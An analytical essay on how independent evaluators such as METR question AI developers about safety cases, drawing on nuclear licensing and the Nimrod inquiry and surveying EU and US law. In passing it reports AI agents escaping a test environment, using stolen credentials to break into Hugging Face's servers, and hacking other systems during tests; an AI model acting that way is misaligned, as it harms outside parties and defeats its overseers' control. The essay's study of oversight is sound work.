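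One such dispute began in 1997, when a group of power companies applied to store used reactor fuel above ground in Skull Valley, Utah. F-16 fighters flew over the valley on their way to a training range. The companies argued that a pilot whose engine failed would nearly always steer away from the site before ejecting. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found the risk acceptable, but the state of Utah disputed this. In March 2003, after hearing from pilots and other experts, the NRC's licensing board ruled that the evidence did not justify relying on pilots to avoid the site. It put the chance of a crash at more than four in a million per year, above the limit of one in a million.

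The companies then argued instead that most crashes would not break open a storage cask. After further hearings the board agreed by two votes to one, and the NRC issued the licence in 2006, almost nine years after the application. Nobody ever built the store. The aircraft dispute was one of many and caused only part of the delay. But even a process a tenth as long would take longer than an AI model remains its developer's best.

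Cross-examination can also expose disagreement inside an organisation. In 1972 and 1973 the NRC's predecessor held about 125 days of hearings on its rules for emergency cooling. Critics questioned the government's researchers, several of whom testified that they doubted the methods behind the rules. The agency tightened the rules at the end of 1973. METR's private interviews at Anthropic had a similar purpose and cost far less. However, interviewed employees are not under oath, and the public cannot read what they said.

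The most useful part of a contested hearing for AI may be the requirement that objections be specific. Utah had to challenge a particular claim about pilots, and the board had to rule on it. Full trials make sense only in the rare cases where a major decision depends on a claim and experts still disagree about it after seeing the records.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan and caught fire (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry. His 2009 report, the Nimrod Review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*).

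BAE Systems wrote the safety case, a team at the Ministry of Defence commissioned it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. All three sent representatives to the 2004 meetings where BAE handed over its work.

BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated their risk. For many of them, it recommended only further work. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the impression at the meetings that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. This gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ a false sense of security.

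A few simple questions could have dispelled that impression. Reviewers could have asked how many hazards were still open and which of them could destroy the aircraft, and asked to see the analysis for the worst one. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the handover meetings. QinetiQ later supported the safety case although its staff had not read BAE's reports.

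The adviser, QinetiQ, did not object partly because it had never established its role, so nobody there clearly had the task of finding fault. It also sent someone to the most important meeting without briefing them properly. The ministry's team was no better placed to challenge BAE, because it had left the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. After accepting the work, the team rated the remaining hazards itself, on a basis Haddon-Cave judged badly flawed.

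Almost everyone involved also assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, so they saw the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk also relied partly on a record of public use without major incidents. Such a record is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare combinations of faults, and weaker still about a model that has just changed.

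Although BAE was willing to mislead, better questions would probably have worked in this case because the unfinished hazards were on record. An adviser who had read the reports could have found them without having to judge anyone's honesty.

### What AI reviewers have and lack

One success and one failure, both chosen with hindsight, are not enough to prove what makes questioning work. But the reactor committee had several advantages that the Nimrod's adviser lacked or did not use.

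| | NuScale | Nimrod | AI reviews in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Specialists in reactor physics, cooling and risk | A qualified company, but a poorly briefed representative | Usually strong on models, weaker on a developer's internal systems |
| Time | About forty meetings over four years | Handover meetings, without reading the reports first | Weeks to a few months |
| Standing to refuse | A legal duty to report, and a public refusal to reach a conclusion | Could have withheld its support, but did not | Can publish criticism, but cannot delay a release |
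| Underlying analysis | Members kept asking for it, and NRC staff could inspect files | Nobody insisted on seeing it | Depends on what the developer agrees to share |

AI reviewers' habits most closely resemble the reactor committee's. METR asked Anthropic for details about training pressure after receiving a reassuring answer, much as March-Leuba did about boron. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were also inclined to ask for details, but had little chance to question the company.

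The largest difference between these reviews and those of AI developers is the reviewer's formal standing. The committee could not veto NuScale's design, but its letter of 1 June mattered because the law required its report and the NRC would have had to go against a published refusal to approve the reactor. An AI developer can release a model while its reviewer is still waiting for an answer, as happened with Opus 4.6.

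Developers could narrow this gap by contract. The contract could let the reviewer return a verdict of "unable to conclude" that names the missing analysis, and require the developer to publish that verdict before release. It could also specify who may release the model anyway and require that person to give reasons. Then, if the company that sells Larch could not say which requests bypass its filter, the reviewer could return that verdict instead of having to call the model dangerous or accept that it is safe.

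## What makes developers answer truthfully

When NuScale answered questions about its reactor, federal rules required everything it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Anthropic had no such duty when METR questioned it about Opus 4 in 2025. It answered because it had agreed to a review, and METR had to take many of the answers on trust.

An examiner of Larch's company needs permission to ask which requests skip the filter and access to the logs to check the answer. The company has to face consequences for a false answer, and an engineer who knows about the contractors' tool must be able to mention it without losing his job. The examiner also has to be free to publish what she learns, because otherwise the company can listen to her objection and carry on as before.

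Access to a developer's logs can partly make up for weak penalties. Suppose an honest answer would delay Larch's launch at a cost of $20 million, and one false answer in ten is detected. A company that cared only about money would lie unless the penalty exceeded $200 million. If inspecting the logs let the examiner catch half of all false answers, any penalty above $40 million would be enough. Access also exposes honest mistakes, which no penalty for lying can prevent.

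### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic checked METR's October 2025 review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR described an informal understanding that the company would look for leaks of confidential information, and that METR's conclusions about risk would not need the company's approval. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages that Anthropic planned to redact from its own risk report.

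METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's objections. It found the redactions justified but recommended summarising some of the redacted information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added a few details. Readers can't judge redactions themselves, so they benefit when someone who has seen the full text tells them whether the redacted parts matter.

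For the reviews it published in March and May 2026, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. In March, METR reworded one minor objection that revealed too much about changes in training, and in May it reported no redactions. Both times it wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

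A company's veto over publication can do harm even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know that their work might be blocked have a reason to soften it. Readers also see only the reviews that the company let through.

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall into them.

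Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after the announcement, but they had started work before it, so the old terms still applied and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

Redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did from METR's November assessment. A neutral referee who could read the disputed passages in confidence would be better than the company at judging what belongs in a category.

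#### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
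| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | Redactions in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Redactions of confidential information, and requests for delay |
| Other evaluators | Less access and narrower rights to publish | No others in this first phase |

OpenAI depends less on any one organisation's judgement, and its assessors have different skills. But a problem can fall outside all four assessors' scopes. If one assessor studied Larch's filter and another studied its training, neither might have permission to ask about the contractors' tool. A request for delay is weaker than a veto, though a finding about one model is much less useful once a stronger model has replaced it.

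Developers have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators can take away. METR's *Updates* disclose that in 2026 attackers stole a key to public models from METR, and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an outside organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. Having evaluators work on company equipment keeps those secrets in one place, but it may also let the company see which records they open and guess what they will ask next.

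Evaluators need skill as well as access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because it was in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work.

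### A pilot that companies could leave quietly

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different arrangement in a pilot with four developers, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report last and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval.

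The companies therefore could not veto the final report. But a company could withdraw without outsiders knowing until it approved the use of its information. Readers cannot tell whether a missing developer refused to take part, left partway through or was never invited. A company that disliked its private report could have left after seeing it, so the public report may cover only companies that were content with theirs.

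METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had shaped the work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice if the evaluator treats flattering claims the same way, but readers can't check whether METR did. Letting companies withdraw unnoticed is easier to defend as a way to get four competitors to join a first attempt than as a permanent rule. In a repeat, METR could publish the list of participants on the first day, so that companies could still leave but the public would know.

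### Employees who talk to evaluators

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three researchers. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

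The researchers deny misconduct and accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

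They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes it as saying that communications about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still disclose more than the rules allow. OpenAI continued to work with METR after the dispute. METR published a three-week test of the company's internal monitoring on 22 October and became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November.

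For an examiner, the effect on other employees matters as much as who was right. An engineer who cannot tell which answers might get him fired will give short answers or refer every question to a lawyer. A company can prevent this by stating in writing what staff may tell the evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four hacking incidents did this in broad terms, by allowing employees to share confidential information.

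The evaluator can also protect employees by interviewing many of them and checking what they say against logs. If she interviews only one employee and then reports that an official answer is wrong, the company will know who contradicted it. With fifteen interviews and a log that confirms the point, she can cite the log without naming anyone.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. This covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. An engineer who told the attorney general that contractors skip Larch's filter might be protected, but not for telling METR the same thing.

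### What the law can compel

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest powers to question developers. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information by a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access that may include source code.

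The Commission can fine a provider for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether through negligence or intent. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company remains responsible even if its lawyers wrote the answer. A careless "none" from Larch's company could be punished, so the company has a reason to check before it replies.

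The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems during tests. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies about their testing. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the Act.

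California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication than on questioning developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. This ban could arguably cover a false answer to a private evaluator, because it is not limited to published documents. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and an evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement may find it hard to report the false answer.

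SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. An honest mistake, like Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure, would probably qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the law's full requirements. The European maximum is at least fifteen times as high.

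A law that punishes companies for misdescribing their own safety frameworks can also encourage them to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. The weaker document contains no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally, so Anthropic could hardly misstate its compliance with such provisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

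Calvin also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later walked back that explanation. Nothing suggests that it had lied, so a penalty for lying would have made no difference, but a follow-up question about the evidence for the explanation might have helped.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can sue over missing reports and false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The audits' value will depend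 on who chooses the auditors and what they may inspect.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel answers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, which deters an individual much more than a fine the company pays.

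However, the FTC is investigating unfair or deceptive business practices, not whether a model might cause a catastrophe. It can ask whether Larch's company misled customers about the filter, but it has less reason to ask whether the filter is good enough to keep someone from making a chemical weapon.

#### Duties and promises

On 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. These dates come from a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

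| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can the company withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Not while it offers the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | No |
| FTC demands for documents and testimony | Under way | No, though it can challenge a demand |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No |
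| Auditors under the White House accord | Promised by 31 December | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic and agreed at OpenAI | Yes, subject to any contract |

Companies do withdraw promises. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. A public promise can have some legal force, because the FTC has long treated broken promises to consumers about matters such as privacy as deceptive. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder for a promise about safety audits than for one about how their data is handled.

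Laws can also change. Calvin objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, though some of the reasons are stronger than others.

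- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
- METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars.
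- METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

Gyges ranks the last objection lowest, but it matters most for getting truthful answers. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners for asking awkward questions, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can dismiss them. US law also bars senior bank examiners from taking a paid job at a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave their post. No such law covers METR's staff, and one member of its autumn team had discussed a job with Anthropic, although a colleague reviewed that person's work.

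The staffing objection is weaker. Six people cannot watch everything that happens at Anthropic, but financial auditors don't examine every transaction either. A small team can still deter false answers if it chooses what to check and the company cannot predict its choice. METR can also grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

The evidence on money is mixed. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. That rule does not cover foundations whose donors have invested in those companies, so the RAND grant could comply with it and still be fair to ask about. Gyges concedes there is no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. If the grant was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh of the total.

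METR's free use of models is harder to dismiss because it conflicts with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses large amounts of free model access for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It could avoid the problem by paying the market price, which it can now afford.

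Anthropic uses embedded evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help attackers, and some is commercially valuable. Instead, it gives outsiders deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. So far it has promised only a proposal, which it aims to make by 15 December, for how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. If a government paid for the evaluators and guaranteed their access, Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement at will. The social ties, which Gyges considers the most serious problem, would remain.

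METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence and concluded that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it agreed with the company's overall risk rating. Either an honest reviewer of fairly safe models or a reviewer reluctant to upset the company could have produced that record.

### Publishing evidence before verdicts

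Readers could judge a reviewer better if they could see the same evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying AI companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are usually too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators generate and publish much more evidence.

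She gives three reasons. Companies find it hard to share detailed safety methods privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from what they publish. Outside scientists could help set standards, and they gain less from rapid progress than company employees do. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, others can tell which evaluators are competent, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

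Cotra works at METR, which tried to meet this standard when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of the standard. Brinsa complained that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence.

Her argument also challenges adversarial questioning, because she wants investigations to be more like ordinary science and less like attempts to disprove a safety case. An examiner who asks only about the safety case's claims will miss dangers that the company never mentioned. But questions can also produce new evidence, as METR's question about training pressure did. The examiner can start with the safety case, then ask about anything new that the answers reveal.

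Employees may say less to an evaluator who publishes her evidence if they expect to read their words in the report. She can limit this by publishing the measurements and records she found without identifying who told her where to look.

### Hostile and friendly questions

An examiner who treats every answer as a probable lie will make honest staff guarded. If the review is voluntary, the company may also end it. A company under legal compulsion has to keep answering, but executives who testify with lawyers beside them have good reason to say no more than the question requires. Compulsion works best for narrow questions with a definite answer, such as whether a log exists.

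Friendly questioning reveals more of what an examiner did not know to ask about. An engineer who sees the examiner as a colleague may mention the contractors' tool over lunch. But after weeks in the same office, the examiner may find it hard to write that the engineer's safeguard does not work, especially if she hopes to return. METR's choices in the *Frontier Risk Report* show how this can affect a review even when everyone acts in good faith.

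Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". Outside critics need the company's records to make their criticism accurate, and giving them those records is harder than welcoming their criticism. The people who have the records depend on the company's goodwill.

Evaluators could divide the work between two teams. An embedded team would talk to staff, collect records and ask open questions in a friendly way. Colleagues who had never met the staff would then read the material, look for the weakest step in the argument and write the verdict. If they needed more answers, they would send the embedded team back with specific questions. Members of the embedded team should rotate to other companies after a fixed time, before friendships make criticism awkward.

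The contract should let the evaluator publish every question the company declined to answer, even if the answer would have been confidential. Publishing a question such as "Which requests skip the filter?" gives away no secret, and a company that refused to answer it would have to explain why.
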